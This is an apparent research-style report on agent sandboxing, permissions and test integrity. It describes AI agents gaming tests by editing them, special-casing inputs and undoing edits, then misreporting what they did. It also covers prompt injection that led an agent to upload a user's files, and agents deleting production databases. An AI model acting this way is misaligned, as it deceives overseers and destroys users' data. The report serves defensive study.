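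An agent could be asked to improve L3M's own source code. If a change breaks a proved guarantee, the new version does not build. But an agent that can also edit the theorem can weaken it until the proof succeeds. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification and the criteria for judging a change.

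## Does write protection keep an agent from altering the tests that grade it?

Write protection can stop an agent from editing its tests, but not from writing code that passes them without doing the job. Suppose Dana asks her agent to repair a function in /home/dana/project and to keep working until the tests pass. The tests are in the same folder, so the agent can edit them too. If it deletes a failing check, the test program prints the same success message as after a real repair.

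That message can affect much more than one repair. Companies train models by rewarding runs that pass tests, researchers rank models by pass rates, and some agents revise their own harness and keep whichever version scores best. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of such agents, points out that this kind of search amplifies any shortcut the scoring leaves open. If one version in a hundred happens to weaken a test, it gets the highest score and the next round starts from it. Logs need protection too, because people use them to find out how an agent earned its score.

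### Tasks with no honest solution

A pass alone does not reveal whether the agent earned it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got round this by creating tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. They started from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has repairs to real open-source projects. They had a language model change the tests in one of two ways:

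- A one-off change alters the expected result of a single check. If the correct value of f(2) is 4, the test now requires 5.
- A conflicting change keeps the correct check and adds a contradictory one, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

No program that follows the instructions can pass either version. Zhong and colleagues told agents in the prompt to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests. Every pass therefore counts as cheating, and the ideal score is 0%. They discarded any SWE-bench task that could still be passed with the known correct repair or without any repair. This left 349 tasks of each kind, and they took another 103 of each from LiveCodeBench.

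On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. These rates are for 2025 models.

Cheating rates also depended heavily on the set-up. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. When the agent could also end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the cheating therefore happened because the harness kept sending the agent back to a task it could not finish.

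Some of the tasks also had unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files. An agent might repair such a file in good faith and have the pass counted as cheating. But this cannot explain most of the result, because even if GPT-5 had passed all 54 broken one-off tasks, leaving them out would lower its cheating rate only from 76% to about 72%.

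### Read-only tests and hidden tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on SWE-bench:

| Access to the tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | the high rates above | good performance on the original tasks |
| Read-only | prevents edits to the tests, but other methods still work | restores the performance lost by hiding the tests |
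| Hidden | successful cheating falls to nearly zero | worse performance on the original tasks |

In the read-only condition, the scoring program put the original tests back before grading, so an edit could not raise the score even if the agent managed to make one. How much this helps depends on how a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

| How the agent gets the pass | Do read-only tests prevent it? |
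|---|---|
| It edits the test | yes |
| It recognises the tested input and returns the expected answer | no |
| It returns an object that counts as equal to anything | no |
| It counts calls and gives a different answer the second time | no |

The last three methods use only the agent's own code, which the agent must be able to write. If a faulty test requires f(2) to equal 5, the agent can add a line that returns 5 for the input 2 and leave the rest of the function correct. This doesn't change the test file, and file permissions can't block that line while allowing legitimate ones. The third method works because the test program runs the agent's code as part of the test, so that code can control the result of a comparison.

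When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. When GPT-5 and o3 cheated, they used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Read-only tests were therefore most effective against models such as Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests makes it hard for the agent to write special cases for them, because it doesn't know which inputs to single out. Hiding them also makes honest work harder, probably because the agent can no longer learn from a failed test and because a written description often leaves out details that the tests specify. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests where feasible, or at least making them read-only. Dana could also show the agent some tests and hide others, so it gets feedback but cannot tailor its code to every test.

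### How newer models behave

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, ran newer Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, keeping the original scoring and the prompt against cheating:

| Model | Year of test | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 50% |
| o3 | 2025 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 28–30% |
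| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 18% |

The newer Claude models cheated less, though the comparison is rough because the 2026 runs had a different length limit. But notes from earlier work could make them cheat more. Liang and colleagues had each model keep notes during ten sessions of legitimate maintenance, in which the program was correct and the test was out of date. The notes often included a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". With its notes loaded, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the impossible tasks, up from 29% without them, while Fable 5 barely changed. Much of the extra cheating was editing tests, which read-only access would have stopped.

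In another experiment, Liang and colleagues made the program read-only and left the tests writable. The program had a fault, such as giving an unknown user role an administrator's rights, and the test correctly detected it. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem. In the 27 cases that involved security, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 hid the fault in 77–80% of runs with notes, and in at most 15% without. Across all 50 cases, the agents usually hid the fault by rewriting the test to require the faulty result. Anyone who later repaired the program would then see the test fail. If Dana locks a program against changes, she should lock its tests too.

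*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 runs (21.7%), Opus 5.5 in 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. The agents could write to the tests, but every cheating solution relied on a special case and none left an edited test behind, so read-only tests would probably have made little difference. Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case tests reduced its cheating on 60 tasks from 22 instances to 1. These were single-function problems, where a special case is easy to write.

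Other results from 2026 vary widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 runs on the paper's own set of impossible tasks. A Qwen model edited the test file in 18 runs despite an explicit instruction not to, and described the edit as a bug fix. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of ordinary programming tasks. It classed 36 of 49 apparent passes by Fable 5 as violations, compared with 4 of 36 by its successor, Fable 5.1. The count was 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra.

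The rates differ so much between releases that a low rate for one model is weak evidence that the next will have one too. Anyone who relies on a model's good behaviour has to measure it again after each update, whereas a read-only test file blocks edits from any model.

### Keeping the grader out of a harness that changes itself

A harness often runs the tests, keeps the log and applies the permissions, so an agent allowed to rewrite its harness may be able to change all three. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose that a harness open to revision must never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. They cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests, edited scoring scripts and suppressed error codes when those files were writable. Another audit found that commercial coding agents could delete their own logs.

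To follow the rule, developers keep the grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. They also never give a revised harness wider access than the version it came from had, so it can't loosen its own permission settings.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSIHub*, built a similar separation into a framework for improving agents automatically. A researcher lists the files that may change, such as the agent's prompt and tools. Each round then follows these steps:

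1. A coding agent studies earlier runs and proposes edits.
2. The framework compares the files that actually changed with the list, and rejects the proposal if any edit falls outside it.
3. It saves the accepted version and scores a clean copy, using an evaluator that the agent may not edit.
4. It writes the score to the record itself. The agent's side can add comments but cannot change the score.

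Wang and colleagues tried to break this arrangement in seven scenarios, running each one 30 times on each of two benchmarks. In one scenario, they tried to modify the evaluator's files, and the framework rejected all 60 attempts before scoring. It also blocked edits to other files outside the list, attempts to read protected test data, and forged results. The remaining scenarios interrupted a run to test whether it recovered correctly. All 420 trials ended as required.

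The 60 attempts repeated the same kind of attack, so they are good evidence that the check works as designed but weak evidence about attacks nobody has tried. If they had been a random sample of possible attacks, the true failure rate would probably be below 5%.

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to the boundaries and attacks they tested. They assume a trustworthy host, working file protections and a valid evaluator, and they state that RSIHub "does not contain hostile code". Some of the editable parts may run directly on the host, where malicious code could presumably reach the evaluator without proposing an edit to it. The trials used fixed improvement procedures, and Wang and colleagues did not evaluate RSIHub's mode in which another agent revises the procedure between rounds.

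Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let an agent write new rules for its own behaviour, while a separate program decides which of them to keep. The agent's tools cannot edit the evaluator, the program that makes the decision, the stored test cases or the record of past decisions. A new rule takes effect provisionally, and the program then reruns up to three earlier failures and up to two cases that contain behaviour worth protecting. Scores run from 0 to 1. With Δ as the change in a score, the program keeps the rule only if both conditions hold:

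- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the measure the rule is meant to improve, in at least one of the earlier failures
- Δ > −0.05 on every measure, in every case it reran

Where no suitable cases exist, the program watches the next three sessions instead, which is weaker evidence and cannot detect harm to other behaviour.

Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not trying to get round the system. In their system, the agent's tools define the boundary, so an agent with a shell could bypass it, as happened with Gemini CLI's path check. If the agent has a shell, the evaluator should run under another account or on another machine.

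### Edits that leave no trace

Comparing the test files before and after a run does not detect edits that the agent undoes before the run ends. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 altered the failing test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next step. Ghosh found the edits only because a program outside the sandbox had recorded and digitally signed every tool call.

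Read-only tests would have prevented those edits, but a record of the agent's actions also captures ones that nobody thought to forbid. The agent must not be able to write to that record, since even an append-only log accepts false entries. Ghosh demonstrated a related weakness with scripted agents. A single rewrite of a transcript stored in the sandbox hid two tool calls, including the theft of a fake credential, from a simple keyword checker, while the signed record still contained both. Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript in 40 runs, so the demonstration shows that the weakness exists but doesn't show that models exploit it.

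A person or program still has to interpret the record. In Ghosh's main study, a language model acting as judge identified all 55 cheating solutions, while fixed rules applied to the record found 27. But special cases are easy to spot in a short function. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues' judges caught only 42–65% of cheating. One judge accepted an agent's claim that it had kept the wrong behaviour for compatibility with older software.

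Asking the agent for a final report may also help. When Ghosh did this, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheating runs. Without such a request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52. But *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found that models gave the user a clear explanation in only 27% of cheating runs, so Dana should not rely on the agent to disclose cheating.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that its capability estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in any public model on the same harness.

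### A protected test can still be a poor one

A tamper-proof evaluator can still approve a harmful change. Tayebati and colleagues' program rejected 383 proposed rules after rerunning past cases. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the problem they were written for but made something else worse. A tamper-proof evaluator that checked only the original problem would have accepted all 211. The program reran at most two protected cases for each rule, so it probably missed some harmful rules.

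Wang and colleagues' results include a similar problem. One method raised an agent's score on a set of banking tasks from 27 to 32 out of 97. On the 27 tasks withheld from the improvement process, the score fell from 9 to 7. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop of two tasks could be chance, but the results on the withheld tasks are no evidence that the improvement carries over to new work.

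For her own project, Dana could keep the original tests where the agent cannot write, run them on a copy of its finished work in a fresh environment, and hide a few of them from the agent. She would have to check the hidden tests especially carefully, because an agent may report a fault in a test it can read, but a fault in a hidden test would make an honest solution fail.

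## How narrow can permissions be before the agent stops being useful?

Permissions can be very narrow when someone can list in advance what a task needs, but a coding agent discovers many of its needs as it works. A second request may need different permissions from the first, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the model's input may already contain untrusted text by then. Clearing that input before working out new permissions is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned about the project.

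### A failing build

Suppose Dana's project has stopped building, and she asks her agent to fix it. The cause, which has yet to be found, is that an outside library dropped a function in its latest version.

| What the repair needs | When the need becomes clear | What happens if a policy refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's source code and build file | from the request | the agent cannot start |
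| Read the compiler and system libraries in /usr | from the request, since any build needs them | the build fails for a new reason |
| Write to the build folder and temporary files | from the request, for the same reason | the compiler cannot save its output |
| Read the library's installed code, outside the project | after the agent sees the error | the agent has to guess what replaced the function |
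| Write to one source file | after the agent finds the faulty call | the agent can describe the repair but not make it |
| Write to the file that records library versions, and use the network | only if the agent decides to go back to the old version | the agent cannot restore the old version |

A strict policy based on the request alone would cover the first three rows, so the agent could reproduce the error but not repair it. Dana could instead allow writing throughout the project and downloads from the package site. That would cover every row, but a hostile comment in the library's code could then lead the agent to change any file in the project.

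The last two rows are alternative repairs, and each needs a permission that the other doesn't, so two different sets of permissions count as "least privilege" for this task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found the same ambiguity in permissions for online services, in about 30% of tasks that used Microsoft's permissions and 3% of those that used Google's. Its tasks came from the companies' published permission tables, not from agents at work, so the real rates may differ.

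### What standard security controls cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much agents lose under restrictions that many companies already apply. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. The strictest level drew on SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

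- For least privilege (AC-6), the agent ran under an ordinary account that could not regain root's powers.
- For access control, information flow and process isolation (AC-3, AC-4 and SC-39), the system folders were read-only and the agent could write only to a few working folders.
- For boundary protection (SC-7), all traffic went through a proxy that the agent could not reconfigure and that permitted 205 listed sites, plus the harness's own provider.

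Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points compared with unrestricted root access, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost.

Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost root privileges, and to 65.1% with all the restrictions. About three quarters of the total drop came from working without root. Dana's agent already runs under an ordinary account, so the remaining restrictions might have relatively little effect on its success rate.

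The agents seldom gave up when the policy blocked them. On two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied closely, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agents built missing tools from source or looked for substitute data. Blocked network connections made up about 90% of all recorded refusals, often because agents kept retrying. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so a list of permitted sites in their instructions might have saved some of this effort.

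The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed. On 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Dana can run the same check by trying a known good version of her build under the planned restrictions before she gives the agent the job.

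The study covers one benchmark, and its funder, Accomplish AI, employs Davidovich and colleagues. It measures how much the restrictions hinder the agent, not how many attacks they stop.

### Why most of the disk stays readable

Even the strictest level in that study left reading unrestricted. Codex and Claude Code also leave most of the disk readable by default. This is convenient because the failing build uses a compiler, libraries and downloaded packages in many different folders, and few people could list them all. But the agent can also read Dana's cloud credentials, her SSH keys and the files in her other projects that contain passwords.

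A deny list blocks chosen paths and leaves the rest readable. It works well for secrets the task doesn't need. Dana can hide her cloud credentials from the agent's commands, and the build will run as before.

Hiding a file from the agent works badly when a program the agent starts needs that file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that worked on a fluid flow simulator. Some source files contained unpublished or licensed research. The compiler had to read them, but the agent was not supposed to, because anything it reads goes to the model's provider. The sandbox could restrict access to paths but could not distinguish the compiler from the agent's other commands.

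Roy's harness also had rules against particular commands that named the protected files. Over five weeks, these grew from 14 rules to 586, all to protect two paths. Roy then listed 15 ways the contents could reach the agent and judged that five were covered by neither the rules nor the sandbox. He had seen only two of the 15 refused in practice and worked out the rest from documentation and the rules. The rules also blocked harmless work. Of 64 refusals in seven weeks, 54 stopped a whole line of commands because one command in it mentioned something protected.

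Roy suggests instead keeping the protected files under a second account, which runs the build and returns a filtered result. But compiler errors quote lines of source code, so letting them through leaks some of the protected text, and removing them keeps the agent from seeing what to fix. He recommends this arrangement for protected files that are stable and separate from the code the agent edits.

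### Credentials that can do less

Credentials are easier to protect than source files, because the agent needs the access they provide but doesn't need to read them. If Dana's build downloads a private package, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the password to the request, as Claude Managed Agents does for supported services. If the agent has to hold a credential itself, Dana can issue one that only reads from that package site and expires after the session. Someone who steals that credential can still read packages from the site until it expires.

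Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a token for one session, with fewer permissions than the user's own credentials, and can revoke it separately. In one leak, a hostile file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's own service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on its list of permitted sites. A proxy now blocks requests to the service unless they carry the session's own token.

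Online services usually limit programs through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without the password. The user grants permissions called scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises scopes for covering a kind of operation rather than the particular one a task requires. Permission to make bank transfers, for example, covers more than the one transfer the user asked for. The paper proposes authorising the specific operation, including its details.

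### Who decides what a task needs?

| Source of the policy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dana writes it by hand | she can read it, and the agent has no part in it | she has to predict every need |
| An administrator sets it for everyone | users and agents cannot loosen it | it has to suit many tasks, so it is too broad for most of them |
| The agent asks during the work | it follows the needs that actually arise | it interrupts Dana, who may approve out of habit |
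| A model writes it from the task | it can be narrow without much effort from Dana | the model may leave out a need, add too much or follow hostile text |

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

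People who set permissions by hand often allow too much. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although it was advertised only for reading them. *SkillScope* (2026) found excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 published agent skills, or nearly 10%.

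MiniScope calculates the permissions instead. The agent submits a list of the operations it plans to use, and MiniScope finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers them, using a standard optimisation method called integer programming. It treats a scope as more sensitive if it allows more operations. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope not already granted. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same problem to language models, proprietary models from 2025 found the best answer 70–83% of the time and open ones 20–34%. When the proprietary models were wrong, they usually granted too much access.

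MiniScope's calculation of permissions added only 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues designed it to limit the damage from an unreliable agent, and these results cover how broad the permissions were, how much running time they added and how often they interrupted the user, not how well MiniScope resists attacks.

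For a repeated job, such as a nightly build, Dana can also find unnecessary permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time from those requested in a project's instruction files and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, that run didn't need the permission, though an unusual one might, such as a build that has to download a new package.

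### Measured results for policies written by a model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. Few evaluations report all of these.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a policy for each task. The policy names the permitted tools and the values the agent may pass to them, so it can allow Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in material such as emails and web pages, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents' success at ordinary tasks reportedly stayed about the same.

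CapScope, a newer system for coding agents, gives each sub-agent different permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev tested it on repairs to small Python projects in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026). A coordinating agent assigned the work to three others: a runner that ran the tests, a patcher that edited the code and a verifier that ran the tests again. In Dana's case, the runner could read hostile text in the build's output but would not be able to edit the source code, because only the patcher would have that permission.

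The researchers hid an instruction to take an unrequested action in one of five places, such as a README file or the test output. Each row of the table covers 75 runs with one small model, qwen3.5-flash.

| Policy | Runs in which the injected action succeeded | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
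| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with a separate policy for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. The shared policy had to include every permission that any agent needed, so the runner could edit code too. Separating the agents' permissions prevented most of the remaining attacks with no further loss of repairs. The difference between 72 and 68 repairs could easily be chance. The longer time is a clearer drawback, caused partly by agents repeating injected requests after a refusal.

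CapScope checks the command an agent requests but not the code that command runs, so it does not replace a kernel sandbox. It also limits reading only through the file-reading tool, and agents are still allowed to use search commands outside their permitted folders. Progent's AgentDojo tests similarly allowed the non-sensitive read-only tools. The results for both systems, like those of Davidovich and colleagues, therefore provide little evidence of how much less useful an agent would be if its reading were strictly limited.

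### When the policy's author reads hostile text

A model that writes an agent's policy can be misled by the same text that misleads the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's update step to loosen the limits. Progent can't simply ignore tool results, because they sometimes show which permissions a task needs. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a list that Alice emailed, the model writing the policy has to read the email to learn that the job includes posting to Slack. An attacker can use an email to request a new permission in the same way.

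Progent checks each update with an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical rules allows anything that another forbids. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Only updates that narrow the agent's permissions can take effect without approval, so permissions can't grow between approvals, however badly the policy model has been misled. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

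However, the main tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack rate therefore shows only how well the model's policies resisted the benchmark's attacks, without any protection from human approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%, though approval fatigue could make such reviews less effective.

CapScope avoids the problem at the start by having a model propose the overall limit before any agent reads the project's contents. The model sees only the user's request and the file names. Ordinary code then sets the limit, and only the user can expand it. The model therefore has to predict which permissions the task needs without seeing the error. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the model had left out permission to edit the source code.

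Hostile text can still influence how the coordinating agent divides permissions within the limit. All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues did not test hostile file names, which the model receives before it proposes the limit.

MiniScope has a different weakness because it calculates permissions from the agent's own plan. If hostile text has added a deletion to the plan, MiniScope finds the smallest permission that allows the deletion. The attack's success then depends on whether the user grants that permission.

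For the failing build, Dana could set a fixed outer limit herself. The agent could write only in the project and temporary folders and download only from the package site, and it couldn't see her credentials. The kernel and a network proxy would enforce the limit. Within it, a model could choose narrower permissions for each sub-agent, and the harness would prompt her about anything beyond the limit. Even if the model made a mistake, the agent couldn't exceed the limit she set.

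### Should an agent have its own identity?

Dana's agent normally inherits her permissions. This is simple, and the agent cannot reach anything on her laptop that she can't. If her employer removes her access to a project, the agent loses access too. But the agent also gets access unrelated to its work, and a server's records may not show whether Dana or her agent made a change.

Microsoft (2026) argues for giving agents their own managed identities, with permissions that match their roles. It warns that a mistake in those permissions may do more damage than with a traditional service account, because an agent can work across several systems in one job. A separate identity also lets an administrator suspend the agent without locking out the person it works for. But somebody has to maintain the extra account, and its permissions tend to accumulate if nobody reviews them.

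An agent that serves several people can also become a confused deputy. If the agent is allowed to read payroll records and an employee is not, the employee could get them by asking the agent. The service can prevent this by allowing an action only if both the agent and the person it is working for have permission.

Anthropic thinks the answer may be to combine inherited permissions with a separate identity for the agent. It refers companies to NIST's project on agent identity and authorization, and to guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies. Australia's cyber security centre led the guidance, and the other agencies include CISA in the US and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

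## What harm is still possible inside the permitted area, and can it be undone?

An agent can do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. Suppose Dana has set good limits on her agent. The kernel lets the agent's commands write only in /home/dana/project and the temporary folders, the agent can't change its own settings, and a proxy passes traffic only to a short list of sites. The agent can still delete the project, because it has to be able to write there. It can also write code that someone later runs with more authority, and send anything it can read to a site on the list. Dana can restore a deleted file if a good copy exists, but she can't take back a leaked password.

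### Lost work in the project

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 207 of them, somebody suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Of those with known details, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets.

In 58% of the cases, the harm stayed inside the project, where limits on access to outside files don't help. A sandbox would have blocked most of the damage to system files (15%) and to the user's other files (14%). It would have helped less with secrets stored outside the project (13%), because the default sandboxes leave most of the disk readable.

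Many of the agents did something the user hadn't meant. One was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named "~", which the shell treats as an abbreviation for the home folder, and deleted the home folder. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have protected the home folder but not the code. Cowork's no-delete mount would have kept the code files in place, but it doesn't prevent overwriting, which was the more common kind of harm.

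Watching an agent gives little protection once it starts deleting files. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at about 466 a second. Experienced users who let Claude Code run and interrupt it when it goes wrong would have lost thousands of files before they could react.

Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable (23% total loss, 17% partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute.

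The damage also depends on how large the writable area is. In the sample settings that OpenAI published for its own staff, the whole ~/development folder is writable. This reduces approval requests, but an agent working on one project could delete every other project kept there.

### Code that runs after the session

A file that an agent writes inside the permitted area can do damage later, when a program outside the sandbox runs it. In OpenAI's example of an altered copy of Prettier, the editor that runs it is not a child of the sandboxed process, so the altered code gets all of Dana's permissions, including her network access. The log of the agent's session would show only an ordinary write to a project file.

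This can happen without an attacker. If the agent writes a clean-up script with a mistake in a path, the kernel may block the deletion in the sandbox, but the script may then delete the wrong folder when Dana runs it herself outside the sandbox.

Dana could reduce the risk by letting the agent work in a separate copy of the project. She would take back only the source files, review them, and reinstall the outside packages herself, so an altered version of Prettier would be left behind. She would also have to review the file that lists which packages to install, since the agent can edit that too. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifecycle so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it. Starting each job in a fresh environment is one way to do this.

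The source files are still a problem, because Dana wants to run them. She can run new code in a sandbox first, but a test there won't reveal behaviour that appears only under other conditions.

### Data that leaves through a permitted service

In Anthropic's internal exercise, an employee's cloud credentials left the machine in 24 of 25 runs, and no file or network limit prevented it. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

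The investigation also created a smaller risk. Staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A list of permitted sites would probably have stopped that leak, but it did not stop the one from Cowork, in which Claude uploaded workspace files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's address to reach the model, and the same address also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now thinks of permitting a site as permitting everything the site can do.

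The proxy that now checks for the session's own token runs inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An agent that became root in the virtual machine could therefore presumably interfere with the proxy. Anthropic also notes that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp had been dependable, and that the failure was in software it had written itself.

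Wang and Zheng say that filtering by network address is weaker still, because one address may serve many sites, including an attacker's. Their sandbox can instead filter web requests by site, path and method, so Dana could permit downloads from a package site and refuse uploads. To filter encrypted requests, the sandbox has to decrypt them, and the programs inside must accept a certificate it issues. Even a download request contains some text that the program chooses, so the rule makes it harder to send data out but not impossible.

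In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that their test sandbox permitted. Vaughan (2026) describes this service as a proxy for a package registry.

For its own staff, OpenAI allows Codex to reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings also limit the agent to copies of web pages in OpenAI's cache, so it can read a page without contacting the site that published it.

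### Why file and network limits need each other

| | Open network | Network limited to listed sites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads and writes anywhere the account can | any readable file can go to any address | files can leave through the listed sites, and the agent can alter a program that has full network access |
| Agent reads and writes only in the project | project files can go to any address | project files can leave only through the listed sites |

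The file limit keeps the agent from altering a program that has an open connection, and the network limit helps contain the data the agent has to read. According to NVIDIA's red team, blocking network access prevents data theft and remote control of the machine unless the attacker has another exploit. The team also says that blocking writes outside the permitted area prevents several ways of escaping the sandbox or keeping access after the session ends.

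The combination of limits is weaker when another program later runs code that the agent altered, because that program may not be under the same limits. If Dana's editor runs a package that the agent altered, the package can read her SSH keys and send them anywhere, although the agent could do neither.

Wang and Zheng say the remaining danger comes from combining private data, hostile text and a way to send messages out. One sandbox often can't separate them, since an ordinary step may need all three. Sandlock therefore lets a developer split a task into stages with different limits. One stage might read Dana's private error log without network access and write a short question. A second could send that question to a documentation site without seeing the log. The question can still contain private information, so Dana or a program has to check what passes between the stages.

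### Deletions through a remote credential

Some of the best-known deletions involved no local files. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and its customers were using the database.

Raj relays the account of the firm's founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. During a routine task, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting provider. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task.

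No rule about writing local files could have prevented this deletion, because the developer's kernel handled only a network message and the data were on Railway's computers, which accepted the token. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, as would a rule that hid the token's file from the agent, provided somebody knew the token was there.

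Crane also complained that Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation, such as typing DELETE. That step would have done little by itself, since the agent could have typed the word. A confirmation helps only if it requires something the agent doesn't have, such as a code on Crane's phone.

The same request deleted the volume's backups, so PocketOS couldn't use them to restore the database. Live Science reports that customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people who were arriving to collect their cars. The agent's statement that it had guessed instead of checking is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such explanations afterwards.

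*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar loss three months later. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. A password that only the test database accepts would have made the mistake harmless. It would also have protected SaaStr, a startup whose production database a Replit agent had deleted in an earlier case that Raj mentions.

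### Git, snapshots and backups

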